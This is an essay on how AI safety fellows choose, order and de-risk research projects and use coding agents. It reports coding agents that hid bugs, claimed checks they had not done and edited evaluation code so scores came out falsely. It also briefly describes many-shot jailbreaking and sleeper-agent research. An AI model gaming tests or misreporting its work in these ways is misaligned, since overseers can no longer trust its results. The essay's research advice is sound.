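Programmes can also have candidates look for a question before the term starts. Neel Nanda, who leads a large MATS stream on understanding models, runs a paid exploration phase and invites only some participants to the main term. For summer 2026 he planned five weeks online for about 32 people, with about eight places in the main term. In his call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he says that in one earlier round he helped eight to ten people who did not continue to the main term write papers based on their short projects, and that five found other MATS mentors. These are his own counts, but they suggest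 that an exploration phase can produce papers as well as a choice of question. Most participants, however, do several weeks' work without getting a place in the main term.

A shared direction also lets fellows share code, so each has less to build before the first experiment. Anthropic's mentors generally share infrastructure for this reason. Fellows may be less motivated, though, because they have to work on something that another person finds interesting. In *Tips to Make the Most Out of Your Project With Me*, a supervisor says they always ask students to bring their own ideas, because it matters that the work excites them, and tells students that they lead the project.

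This problem is more serious the later fellows learn what their project will be. Hobbhahn asks for applicants who specifically want to work on his monitors, and SPAR's fellows read the proposal before they apply, so people who find the project dull can go elsewhere. Fellows whose mentors assign a project after they arrive don't have that choice, so MATS applicants should ask, before they rank mentors, how the mentors in each stream choose research questions and whether they would consider one the applicant proposes.

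## Questions that give an early signal

Nobody knows on the first day whether a project will work. In a ten-week term, it matters a great deal whether the fellow finds out in the second week or the sixth.

An early signal is a result from early in the term that would change the decision to continue the project. Suppose a fellow wants to know whether safety training removes a bad habit from a model, such as telling users what they want to hear, or only teaches the model to hide it. The fellow can start by checking whether the model has the habit. If it doesn't, there is nothing to remove, and the fellow needs a different model or question.

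Other good news is easy to mistake for an early signal. The same fellow could run a published test of general ability on the second day and have a score by evening, but the project would go on whatever the score was. A fellow can also start with a question whose answer everyone already knows, but the resulting graph will be reassuring without being informative. Encouragement from the mentor who pitched the project is not an early signal either, because the mentor might have been just as encouraging about a project that was going to fail.

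Before running an experiment, a fellow can write down the possible results and what they would do after each. If the next step is always the same, the experiment can wait. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the checks that Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, uses to choose projects. He asks whether he can imagine a result that would change his mind, or whether he already knows what he is likely to learn. He also asks whether he will get feedback within the first week, or even the first day.

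### Which step to do first

Most projects need several things to go right, and the fellow has some choice about which to attempt first. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with whichever step gives the most information per unit of time. He used to do the easy parts first, then find an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. Starting with the hardest part is not quite right either, because a step can seem hard when it is merely long.

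The rule is easiest to derive for a simple kind of project. Every step must succeed, one step's failure has no bearing on another's, the fellow learns the outcome of a step only at its end, and the project stops at the first failure. Step 1 takes t₁ weeks and succeeds with probability p₁, and so on. The fellow reaches the second step only if the first succeeds, so the average time spent is

t₁ + p₁t₂ + p₁p₂t₃ + …

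Now take two neighbouring steps, X and Y, and suppose the fellow gets as far as this pair with probability R. The pair adds R(t_X + p_X·t_Y) to the average if X comes first, and R(t_Y + p_Y·t_X) if Y does. Swapping them changes nothing else. The fellow has already done the earlier steps, and will reach the later ones only if both X and Y succeed, which is equally likely in either order. Writing f for the chance of failure, 1 − p, and cancelling the common terms, X should come first when

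f_X / t_X > f_Y / t_Y

If a step comes directly before one with a higher ratio of failure chance to duration, swapping the two saves time. Repeating such swaps sorts the steps from the highest ratio to the lowest.

The project on hidden habits might have these three steps. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Weeks | Chance of failure | Chance of failure ÷ weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: write and label a large test set | 3 | 10% | 0.03 |
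| B: find a model that clearly has the habit | 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| C: get the safety training to work on a small scale | 1.5 | 30% | 0.2 |

The rule puts B first, then C, then A. That order takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 3 = 2.3 weeks on average. Many fellows would start with A, the test set, because it is the largest task and they know how to do it. The order A, B, C takes 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.1 weeks on average.

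| Order | Average weeks spent | Average weeks spent if the project is doomed |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| B, A, C | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| C, B, A | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| C, A, B | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| A, B, C | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| A, C, B | 4.7 | 4.5 |

All the time saved comes from projects that fail. A successful project takes five weeks in any order, and 31.5 per cent succeed, so successes contribute about 1.6 weeks to the average for every order. In the best order, failures contribute the remaining 0.7 weeks. Since 68.5 per cent of projects fail, that is an average of 1.1 weeks per failed project.

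For a fellow with a fixed term, this difference can decide whether there is time for a second project. A twelve-week term with one week spent choosing leaves about 8.3 usable weeks. If the project fails after 1.1 weeks, 7.2 remain, and the 60 per cent rule would allow a new project with a median of 4.3 weeks. If it fails after 3.7 weeks, the new project's median would have to be about 2.8 weeks.

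Steinhardt also gives a measure for steps that can fail at any time, not only at the end. If failure is equally likely in every hour of work, a step's failure rate is −ln(p)/t. The two measures usually put steps in the same order, as they do for A, B and C, but he gives a close case where the order differs. One task takes half an hour and fails 10 per cent of the time, and another takes four hours and fails 60 per cent of the time. The short task should come first if failures appear only at the end, but the long one should come first, by a small margin, if they can appear at any time.

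Estimates of research time are too rough for such a small difference to matter, and Steinhardt sorts his chances of success only into broad bands. A fellow who knows only that B is quick but risky and A is slow but fairly safe can still put them in the right order. Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. This is one researcher's self-report, and he says other changes also helped.

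### De-risking a step before doing it

A fellow can often find out whether a step will work without completing it. Steinhardt's example is a large dataset that takes a lot of work to download, store and convert for model training. He would first download a few thousand examples, read some of them and calculate a few statistics.

De-risking helps most when the fellow can't choose the order. Suppose that B and C both need the test set, so A has to come first and the project takes 4.1 weeks on average. The fellow could spend a day and a half labelling a tenth of the test set, then use that part for B and C. If this trial would expose most of the ways labelling could go wrong, say 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk, the average drops to 2.3 weeks, about the same as with the best order.

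Another method, suggested by Steinhardt, is to temporarily replace a component that is slow to build with a version that cheats, for example by looking up the correct answers. If the project fails even with a perfect component, it will not succeed with a real one, so the fellow need not build it. He uses this method only when building the component is routine. If the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build it, faking it skips what the fellow most needs to test.

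In theoretical work, a quick test is often to search for a counterexample. Suppose a fellow plans to prove a claim with a technique that would work just as well under weaker assumptions. If the claim is false under those weaker assumptions, the technique can't work under the original ones either. A fellow can sometimes find this out in an afternoon with a small simulation, before spending three weeks on the proof.

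### Nanda's stages and sprints

A fellow needs a list of steps to apply the ordering rule, and may not have one at the start of a project. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides research into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they gather information without a definite hypothesis, and in understanding, they test particular hypotheses. In distillation, they turn the findings into a few well-supported claims and write them up.

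Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. He tells them to run many rough experiments and keep asking whether they are learning fast enough. At this stage, an early signal may be just an oddity worth investigating, or several days without finding one. Once fellows have a hypothesis, they can say in advance what would count against it. Nanda's example of a hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's request in the marker that ends the user's turn.

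In *My research process* (2025), the next post in the same series, Nanda advises researchers to ask how they could discover that a direction is doomed "as fast as humanly possible". He looks for the assumptions that make the project interesting and tests them with the quickest experiment he can think of, even a crude one. He prefers several quick attempts from different angles to one thorough attempt. He also warns that rushing can introduce bugs that waste more time than it saves, and that people who keep switching direction learn nothing.

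Nanda also uses short projects to choose fellows. For the January 2026 term, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. Those he admitted to the exploration phase had three part-time weeks to prepare, which could include projects lasting several days. They then worked full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint, which largely determined who continued. Because the sprint comes before the main term, a failed sprint project takes no time away from it.

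The pairs that continue meet with Nanda for 1.5 hours each week and write a paper. He reports that all his recent fellows published a paper as joint first authors at a leading machine-learning conference. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but it doesn't show how much of the success comes from testing ideas early, because Nanda had already picked the pairs who did best in the sprint.

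### Perez's one-day experiments

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who also supervises MATS fellows, has given more detailed instructions for experiments on language models. In *Tips for empirical alignment research* (2024), he recommends trying an idea in roughly this order, and skipping a stage only for a very strong reason:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models by hand, and improve the instructions as mistakes appear.
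2. Add examples of good answers to the instructions, first a few and then as many as will fit.
3. Generate many answers to each question and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest.
4. Train the model further on examples of the desired behaviour.
5. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers.

Each stage takes longer to set up than the one before, and an idea can fail at any of them. The third stage is also a quick test of the fifth. Before building a reinforcement-learning system, a fellow can read the highest-scoring answers. If those answers are bad, the scoring is wrong and would have ruined the training run too.

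Perez advises shortening experiments that a fellow runs often to about 16 hours, so that they can start one in the evening and read the results in the morning. He suggests using smaller models, or testing on 1,000 or even 300 examples instead of a full dataset. A fellow with 6.5 usable weeks can make about thirty decisions based on results if they arrive every weekday, but only six if they arrive once a week. Even Anthropic's trial week has room for about four overnight runs.

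In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez calls it a warning sign if one round of an experiment takes more than a day. He considers it a clear warning sign if a round takes more than a week or the first experiment needs a month of preparation. When an idea looks promising after a day's work, he writes up the results and motivation and sends them to colleagues for comments before deciding whether to continue.

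One of his own projects changed direction after a weekend's test. He was paying an outside company to write questions that tested models for undesirable traits, such as a desire for power, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators he would get a language model to write the questions instead. By the end of the weekend he had working tests and a method that could produce hundreds. He gave up the other project that had been taking most of his time, because this one was now clearly better.

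Perez could compare two projects because he was running both, but he doesn't recommend this to junior researchers, who find it hard enough to do one project well. He suggests they keep track of alternatives by talking to people and writing two-page outlines. Pausing for a week to de-risk a different idea might then make sense.

### Early results that mislead

Small, quick experiments can give the wrong answer, so a fellow who relies on them may drop good projects. Whether a trial's result is worth acting on depends on how often such trials come out positive for projects that would work and for projects that wouldn't.

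Suppose a fellow thinks a project has a 40 per cent chance of working. A trial on a small model would come out positive 80 per cent of the time if the project would work, and 30 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. A negative result then lowers the chance to 16 per cent, which is low enough for many fellows to stop. But if the behaviour depends on abilities that small models often lack, the trial might be positive only half the time even when the project would work. A negative result would then lower the chance only to 32 per cent. Most fellows would carry on regardless, so the trial, though quick, would not help them decide whether to stop.

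Nanda recommends small models mainly for checking that code works before running it on the model of interest, which avoids much of this problem. Perez's first stage also avoids it, because a fellow can prompt the strongest models for very little money. Toy experiments can also give overly encouraging results. If a fellow instructs a model to protect itself at all costs, it may well do so, but that is weak evidence about how models behave without such instructions.

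A null result in the first week may be caused by a bug. The usual safeguard is a control, a run of the same code on a case where the answer is known. If the code can't detect a well-replicated effect, its failure to detect a new one isn't evidence against the new effect. Perez gives a simple check for training a model to choose between two answers. A model that guesses at random has a loss, the standard measure of error in training, of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If the loss on new examples stays above that, the model has learned nothing useful, and the fellow should check the code and training settings before abandoning the idea.

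Even a correct null result covers only one way of carrying out the idea. Steinhardt compares it to testing 0.1 per cent of the possible versions, so he always asks why something failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. A commenter on Perez's tips doubts that anyone can really disprove an abstract idea in this field, or learn much that generalises from failing to get one idea to work, and would rather try many different approaches quickly.

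The commenter's advice suits a different kind of project, in which any one of several approaches would be enough. The fellow then wants to succeed as soon as possible, and by the same algebra, with success in place of failure, the approach to try first is the one with the highest chance of success per week. Many projects contain both kinds of step. For example, the fellow may need both a model with the habit and a way of training it, but need only one of four possible training methods to work.

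Steps can also fail for the same reason. If B and C both depend on the model being capable enough, success at B makes failure at C less likely. In the extreme case, C fails only when B does, so C carries no risk once B has succeeded, and the three-week test set should come before C. After each step, a fellow should re-estimate the chances for the remaining steps.

### The audience test for governance projects

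Governance projects seldom fail because an experiment comes out negative. A fellow can usually finish a report, but may then discover that nobody needed it. Getting someone to use the answer is therefore the step most likely to fail, and the fellow can reduce that risk in the first week.

The test needs a specific person who can reply, rather than a general audience such as "policymakers". The fellow writes a page that sets out the question and two or three answers the research might give, then asks what the reader would do differently in each case. For example, a fellow might plan to study whether AI companies should have 24 or 72 hours to report a security breach. If the official drafting the rule replies that the law already fixes the deadline, the fellow has lost only half a day. If the official asks whether the results will be ready before a consultation closes, the fellow has a reason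 to continue and knows when to finish.

Replies to a research idea are hard to interpret because few people tell a newcomer that their idea is useless. Sending five or ten ideas and asking the reader to rank them works better, because the reader can put an idea last without rejecting it. A reader who adds a question of their own or passes the list to a colleague has given stronger evidence than one who calls the topic important.

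The signal will not be early if the official takes three weeks to answer. Fellows can write to several readers before the term starts, and meanwhile ask people who deal with them regularly. For demonstrations meant to influence policy, Perez similarly suggests talking to people in close touch with policymakers, because the uncertainty is about what would persuade policymakers.

Some worthwhile projects fail the audience test. Research that prepares for an emergency may have no readers until the emergency comes, and a fellow may choose a topic mainly to become an expert in it. The fellow and mentor should agree on such a purpose beforehand, so that they don't take a lack of interest as a reason to stop or, worse, a little polite interest as a reason to go on.

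Technical projects can fail in the same way. When Perez circulates a two-page outline of a project, the most useful comment is often that even complete success wouldn't matter much. Experiments can't settle whether a result would matter. Before the "sleeper agents" project, which studied models with hidden harmful behaviour that survived safety training, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of model would be worth building.

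### Whether early signals favour shallow questions

A commenter on Perez's interview objected that he chooses projects by starting from "what seems quick and easy" and paying attention to what others are discussing. The commenter expected this to produce publications reliably but have almost no effect, because someone else would probably have done much the same work.

Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing lines of safety research are promising but understaffed, so doing the next experiment quickly and well makes a real difference. He accepted that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks those lines are unpromising or already overstaffed. He also starts some projects from an important problem and works backwards, as he did with sleeper agents. In the interview, he had said that starting from whatever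 seems to work suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor gives them a good direction.

This objection doesn't apply to the ordering rule, which is used only after someone has chosen the project. The rule even makes ambitious projects easier to justify. The example project had less than a one-in-three chance of success, and a fellow who would lose 3.7 weeks by failing might reasonably choose something safer. The risk is much easier to accept if they would lose only about one week.

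The objection is stronger against using early signals to choose between questions, which mentors in short programs will inevitably do. A mentor who rejects every project that needs a month of preparation will reject some of the best ones. Perez acknowledges that training models on human feedback, now a standard technique, may have taken many months of skilled work before it gave any result, and that such an idea can be worth the effort. A ten-week fellow can't do that much work alone, but they can still work on such a question if the mentor's team has already built what the first experiment needs.

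Mentors can reduce the bias by first judging which questions are important, without considering speed, and then comparing how soon each important one would give a signal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar compromise in Nanda's team, which has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now grounds its research in proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for important safety problems. A proxy task gives frequent feedback on a question that would otherwise give none for years. That feedback is useful only to the extent that the task resembles the real problem, so a mentor should check the resemblance before a fellow spends a term improving the score.

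## Setup work before the first experiment

Setup work covers the engineering, data and access that a project needs before its first informative experiment. For the fellow testing whether safety training removes a model's bad habit, it includes opening accounts with model providers, writing code to query the model, preparing training examples and getting the training to run on a rented machine. If this takes two weeks, it uses almost a third of the 6.5 usable weeks in a ten-week term.

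Some projects aim to produce infrastructure, such as the evaluation suites and software tools that MATS accepts as outputs. MATS lists RE-Bench among its fellows' work. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, and its test environments are published for others to use.

A mentor can count code as an output, rather than setup work, if people outside the project would want it even if the fellow's experiment failed. Outputs deserve documentation, testing and a place in the schedule, but the fellow should write as little setup code as possible. Even a benchmark project like RE-Bench involves some setup work, because the fellow needs one rough problem and a way to score it to find out whether the test separates strong performers from weak ones.

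### Where the time goes

After the MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024, most fellows who answered surveys said missing documentation had not seriously held them up. They had more trouble with research methods and the details of machine-learning code, which they often worked out by trial and error. Some wanted help with storing and managing results, keeping software environments consistent across a team, and reinforcement learning for language models. At most 18 of the 36 fellows answered any one survey, all before today's coding agents existed.

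**Training pipelines.** A training pipeline is the chain of programs that turns a set of examples into a trained model and a score. The code has to convert the examples into the format the model expects, load the model onto one or more graphics processors (GPUs), train and save it, load the saved copy to answer questions, and mark the answers. The worst failures give no error message. If the format is slightly wrong, training still finishes but produces a slightly worse model, which a fellow can mistake for a finding. Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, recommend public software for most of these steps. They say one package, Unsloth, trains open models two to five times faster and can fit a large model on a single GPU.

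For a reinforcement learning project, the fellow has to build the tasks and a way of scoring the answers as well as the training. A flaw in the scoring does more damage as training continues, because the model learns to exploit it. According to Kane's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow's compute in early 2026, or $12,000 over the term, and a few fellows who used reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. The autumn allowance of about $18,000 would cover less than half of that. A fellow should therefore estimate the cost of one complete run and the likely reruns before choosing such a project.

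Requesting access to models and datasets is easy, but getting it can take a long time. A fellow may need an account with each company whose models they will test, or permission from whoever owns a dataset. Kane advises fellows to request access to many services in the first week, with about $100 of credit on each, and then see which ones suit them. Fellows who know their mentor and research agenda two months ahead can make the slower requests before the term starts.

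**Compute.** Kane had never used a GPU before the programme and tried several arrangements before finding one that worked well. At first he ran experiments overnight. He got results much sooner once he realised that, for an experiment made up of many separate runs, 32 GPUs can do in half an hour what two GPUs do in eight hours. His software added two to six minutes to the start of every machine, and the provider sometimes had too few free GPUs in the region that held his data. He now recommends Modal, which runs a researcher's ordinary code on rented GPUs. He says it costs about one and a half times as much as his earlier provider but takes almost no time to manage. The extra cost is worthwhile for a fellow who would otherwise leave part of the allowance unspent.

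Two fellows who install different versions of the same package can get different numbers from the same code. If nobody has recorded which settings produced which result, the team may have to rerun the experiment. Preventing this requires tests, code review and a shared system for logging runs, all of which take time in the first weeks.

Hughes and Perez suggest leaving most setup work until later. They distinguish a "de-risk mode", in which the researcher answers an urgent question with rough code in a notebook, from an "extended project mode" with structured, tested code. Perez spends about 75 per cent of his time in de-risk mode. He used about 50 lines of code to first test many-shot jailbreaking, which defeats a model's safeguards by filling the prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Notebooks are prone to bugs because researchers can run the cells out of order, so a fellow should rerun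 any promising result from a clean script before building on it.

### How programmes shorten setup

Public tools already do much of the routine work. TransformerLens is a library for examining the internal workings of language models, and Inspect is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing models. Inspect connects to many models, sends them large numbers of requests at once and lets the researcher read every input and output. Hughes and Perez think it can greatly speed up research, but only after the researcher has spent time learning it. A fellow who knows in November that they will be testing models in January can learn Inspect before the term starts.

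Some mentors also maintain code for their own fellows. Hughes and Perez released two repositories used by Perez's MATS fellows, one of common tools and one of worked examples. The common tools repository, *safety-research/safety-tooling* (Hughes, Paleka and colleagues), lists thirteen contributors to its first version. The mentors in the Anthropic stream at MATS generally share such infrastructure, whichever of them supervises the project.

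Anthropic expects participants in its Fellows Program to work mainly with external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs for commercial models. This simplifies setup, probably by sparing fellows from learning the company's internal systems, and lets them keep using the same code after they leave. It also rules out some research questions, since fellows cannot examine a commercial model's internals through a public API.

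### When shared code pays for itself

Suppose a stream needs a test environment that would take one fellow four of the 6.5 usable weeks to build properly. If eight fellows share the work equally, each spends half a week on it.

| Fellows sharing the work | Building time each | Usable weeks left | Largest median project under the 60 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 2.5 | 1.5 weeks |
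| 2 | 2 weeks | 4.5 | 2.7 weeks |
| 4 | 1 week | 5.5 | 3.3 weeks |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 6 | 3.6 weeks |

The table overstates the benefit of sharing code. Eight people cannot realistically build something together in half a week if some parts depend on others. If one person builds it for everyone, the other seven have to wait. Shared code works best when a mentor, an engineer or an earlier cohort has written it before the term begins.

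The table also leaves out the alternative. A fellow working alone would seldom build the full version, and would probably put together something rough that served one project. Let B be the weeks needed to build the shared version, L the weeks each fellow needs to learn it, and q the weeks each would spend on a rough private version. With n fellows, sharing saves time when B + nL is less than nq, or

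n > B / (q − L)

Suppose shared code takes four weeks to build and each fellow half a week to learn, while writing rough code takes each fellow a week and a half. Sharing then breaks even at four fellows, and eight fellows would spend a total of eight weeks on setup instead of twelve. If the shared code is badly documented and takes a week to learn, the break-even point rises to eight fellows. A mentor with two fellows should usually let them write their own rough code or use an existing public tool.

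### What AI coding agents have changed

By late 2026, AI agents can write and debug most of the code described above, and some supervisors have changed how they work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to test a new idea clumsily himself or ask a student to "run something short for signal". He now gets that first answer from a coding agent and a few days of GPU time, without taking up another person's time. If many mentors do the same, they can test their project ideas before pitching them. Fellows will then start with projects that have passed a first check, but they will get less practice at running quick tests, a skill they need.

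The best evidence on research projects comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

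The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. People still had to provide login credentials, set up the repository and patch one bug in the software that ran the agents. So an agent may save a fellow weeks of coding, but the fellow may still have to wait for access.

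However, the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but gave them up after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

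Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team also disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the verdicts were clear, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, so the findings on judgement may soon be out of date. The finding on engineering is unlikely to reverse, because newer models should be at least as good at it.

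Evidence on how much time agents save comes mainly from commercial software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. Proposed code changes per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Their main estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same months, is a 1.46-fold increase. They regard even this as an upper bound for the industry, because the company set no limits on spending and pushed hard for adoption. The effect is also less certain than it would be in a randomised trial, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

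Fellows usually start new code, where developers' gains were largest. Output rose 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, developers also gained only about 12 per cent when they first used the tools, and they needed roughly nine months of use to double their output. A fellow who learns to work with agents during the term will miss most of that gain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. Anthropic sells the agent and analysed its own data, but the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a mentor will get more from the same tool than a newcomer.

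The effect of coding agents on project size depends on how much of the project is coding. A four-week project might consist of a week and a half of coding, one week of waiting for runs, and a week and a half of reading, deciding and interpreting. If an agent cuts the coding to half a week, the project takes three weeks, so the fellow could attempt one about a third larger. If checking the agent's code takes another half a week, the project can grow by only about a seventh. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a fellow who gets working code in an afternoon should not double the scope.

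### Checking what the agent built

Code that runs can still measure the wrong thing. Kane used Claude for all his programming and found it very good at producing code that ran, but it also hid bugs, dismissed bad results as noise and claimed to have done checks that it hadn't. When he asked for a blind review of a dataset, Claude frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name that the reviewing agent saw. When he asked whether a dataset showed a certain trait, it sometimes searched for likely words without reading the responses. He tried running four substantial experiments at once, but all of them had critical flaws because he could not keep track of them well enough to supervise, so he settled on two.

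Kane's account is one person's experience with models from early 2026. But the failures he describes are particularly dangerous in research, because a faulty analysis can still produce a normal-looking graph and, unlike with commercial software, there may be no other users to notice the problem.

*Automating AI Safety*, which came out of a SPAR project, reports a similar problem with older models. The agents sometimes changed the evaluation code while trying to fix an error, which could make scores falsely high or low. The paper recommends a sandbox, a small environment with the tests already in place, where the agent may edit only certain files. A day spent building one could be worthwhile over many experiments. The agents also made much larger mistakes with specialist interpretability packages than with PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, probably because they had seen far less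 code that used them. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but a fellow who uses an obscure package should still expect to read more of the agent's code.

Mentors are unlikely to catch these errors, because their time has not grown with their fellows' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many changes. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss many defects.

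Public AI research code shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that humans typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted changes by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

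A mentor with one hour a week can't read thousands of lines, so the meeting should focus on the mistakes a fellow and an agent are most likely to make together. The fellow can bring twenty raw model responses chosen at random, the result of a control run, and a paragraph explaining exactly what the score measures. Reading the responses takes ten minutes and would expose most of the dataset problems Kane describes.

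AI reviewers can help with the rest. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but mixed the fatal ones with many minor complaints. The agents treated them all as about equally serious. A fellow could run such a review before each meeting and ask the mentor which two or three criticisms matter.

Agents can make speed a weaker reason to share code. If they cut the shared build from four weeks to two and the rough private version from a week and a half to three-quarters of a week, while learning the shared version still takes half a week, the break-even point rises from four fellows to eight. But sharing also reduces checking, because eight private versions can contain eight different sets of hidden bugs, while a team that uses one version has to find each bug only once.

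### When a project should start with infrastructure

Some questions cannot be studied without weeks of building. Testing whether a model trained by reinforcement learning on office tasks starts to deceive its overseers requires creating the tasks, the overseers and the training loop. If fellows only choose projects that need two days of setup, later fellows will also have fewer good tools to start from. Hughes and Perez, who generally favour starting with rough code, accept that a project may begin in extended mode if it needs a lot of infrastructure or if someone has already de-risked it.

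*Automating AI Safety* gives a reason to postpone projects that take months to build. Agents may soon do the building much faster, so completing ten small projects in six months and a big one in the next two may be better than spending seven months on the big one alone. This assumes that agents will cut months of construction to weeks, which nobody has shown for large safety projects, although Kirgis and colleagues' findings about engineering make it more plausible. A mentor with a long research agenda can postpone a project, but a fellow with ten weeks can only choose a different one. *Automating AI Safety* makes an exception for big projects that would substantially advance later work, such as ControlArena, from the UK AI Security Institute.

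Before agreeing to start a project by building a lot of infrastructure, a mentor should insist on a crude test of the research question, such as half a week with a hosted model and a few handwritten tasks. If the infrastructure is also meant for later users, the mentor should count only specific people, such as three fellows already due next term, because tools built for "the community" often end up with no other users. Somebody also has to maintain the code after the fellow leaves, or later users will spend their first weeks repairing it.

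A fellow who spends four weeks building a shared environment loses time for their own research, while later fellows get much of the benefit. At MATS, anonymous reviewers help decide who gets an extension based on a research plan and a poster, and four weeks of infrastructure work leaves the fellow with little to put on a poster. The mentor can avoid this by giving the job to a paid engineer or to a fellow who already has an extension. If a fellow in the main term has to do it, the mentor should make the environment the project's stated output and scope the project to include a small set of results that show it working.

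## Fallback versions, changes of direction and stopping

A fellow whose experiments go badly, or whose project turns out to be twice as large as expected, can respond in four ways. Suppose the fellow planned to test three habits in four models for the project on whether safety training removes a model's habit of flattering users or only hides it.

Narrowing the question means covering less of it, for example by studying one behavior in two models. Switching to the fallback version means doing a smaller project that the fellow and mentor named in advance, such as measuring how often existing models flatter users, without training any. Changing to a new question means dropping both the original question and the fallback, perhaps with little to reuse except skills and some code. Stopping means ending research on the question and spending the rest of the term writing up what happened or helping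 with someone else's project.

Narrowing a project helps when it is too big, but not when it depends on a false assumption. If none of the four models flatters users, testing only two of them won't help. The fallback version would still give a result, because a careful measurement showing that flattery is rare is worth having. A fallback version is therefore most useful when it doesn't depend on the assumption most likely to fail.

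When time is the only problem, narrowing the project is usually the first thing to try, because readers can rely on a complete test of one model behavior but can do very little with three half-finished ones. The fellow should cut models, behaviors and datasets before control runs. Some projects can't shrink much, though, such as a comparison between two training methods, which needs both.

### Writing the fallback version at the start

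AI Safety Camp is a programme in which remote teams work on a project for three months. In its proposal template, it asks would-be project leads to describe the steps, beginning with the first, and to explain what could go wrong and what they would do then. It also asks what is and isn't part of the project, what its most and least ambitious versions are, and what the team will have produced by the end. Leads with a very ambitious project can pick a smaller sub-goal for the camp.

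The least ambitious version of a project is the smallest result worth having if everything works but goes slowly. The backup plan is a response to a particular failure, so it can be a different project. A lead who plans only to test fewer models has prepared for slow progress but still needs a plan for what to do if something fails.

Yuqi Sun's proposal *Catastrophe Unveiled* is an example of the completed template. Sun wants to find rare and dangerous behaviour in AI agents by searching for inputs that make it more likely, without altering the model. The team will first define "behaviour" and get a basic search running on long inputs. If the search takes too much compute or doesn't work, they will use shorter inputs or simpler definitions. The most ambitious version is an efficient search that finds several kinds of catastrophic behaviour in large agents, and the least ambitious is a simple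 search that finds rare outputs in basic exchanges with a model.

This backup plan addresses the risk that searching long inputs takes too much compute, and the team could reuse the code from the first step. But long inputs are part of what makes agents hard to test, so a result on short ones might not carry over. The plan also gives no date or threshold for deciding that the search takes too much compute, and a team that has spent a month improving an algorithm will nearly always think one more improvement might fix it.

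A fallback version should therefore come with a condition and a date, such as "if the search has found no rare behaviour in a long transcript by the end of the fourth week, we switch". Setting the date requires an estimate of how long the fallback version will take. Under the 60 per cent rule, a fallback version with a median of two weeks needs about 3.3 usable weeks. A fellow in a ten-week term who took one week to choose a project has 6.5 usable weeks, so they should switch within the first 3.2 weeks of work. In MATS's autumn 2026 term, that falls shortly before the research plan is due, so a fellow who first thinks about a fallback version while writing the plan is already a little late.

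### How the time to switch runs out

Suppose a fellow has 3.5 usable weeks left and now thinks the project needs a median of five more. Under the log-normal model with a spread of 0.5, the project has a 24 per cent chance of finishing in time, while a new project with a median of three weeks has a 62 per cent chance.

The fellow gives the old project one more week and gets neither good nor bad news. Its chance of success is still 24 per cent, because the five-week estimate already included that week's work. But the new project's chance has dropped sharply, to 36 per cent, because only 2.5 weeks are left for it.

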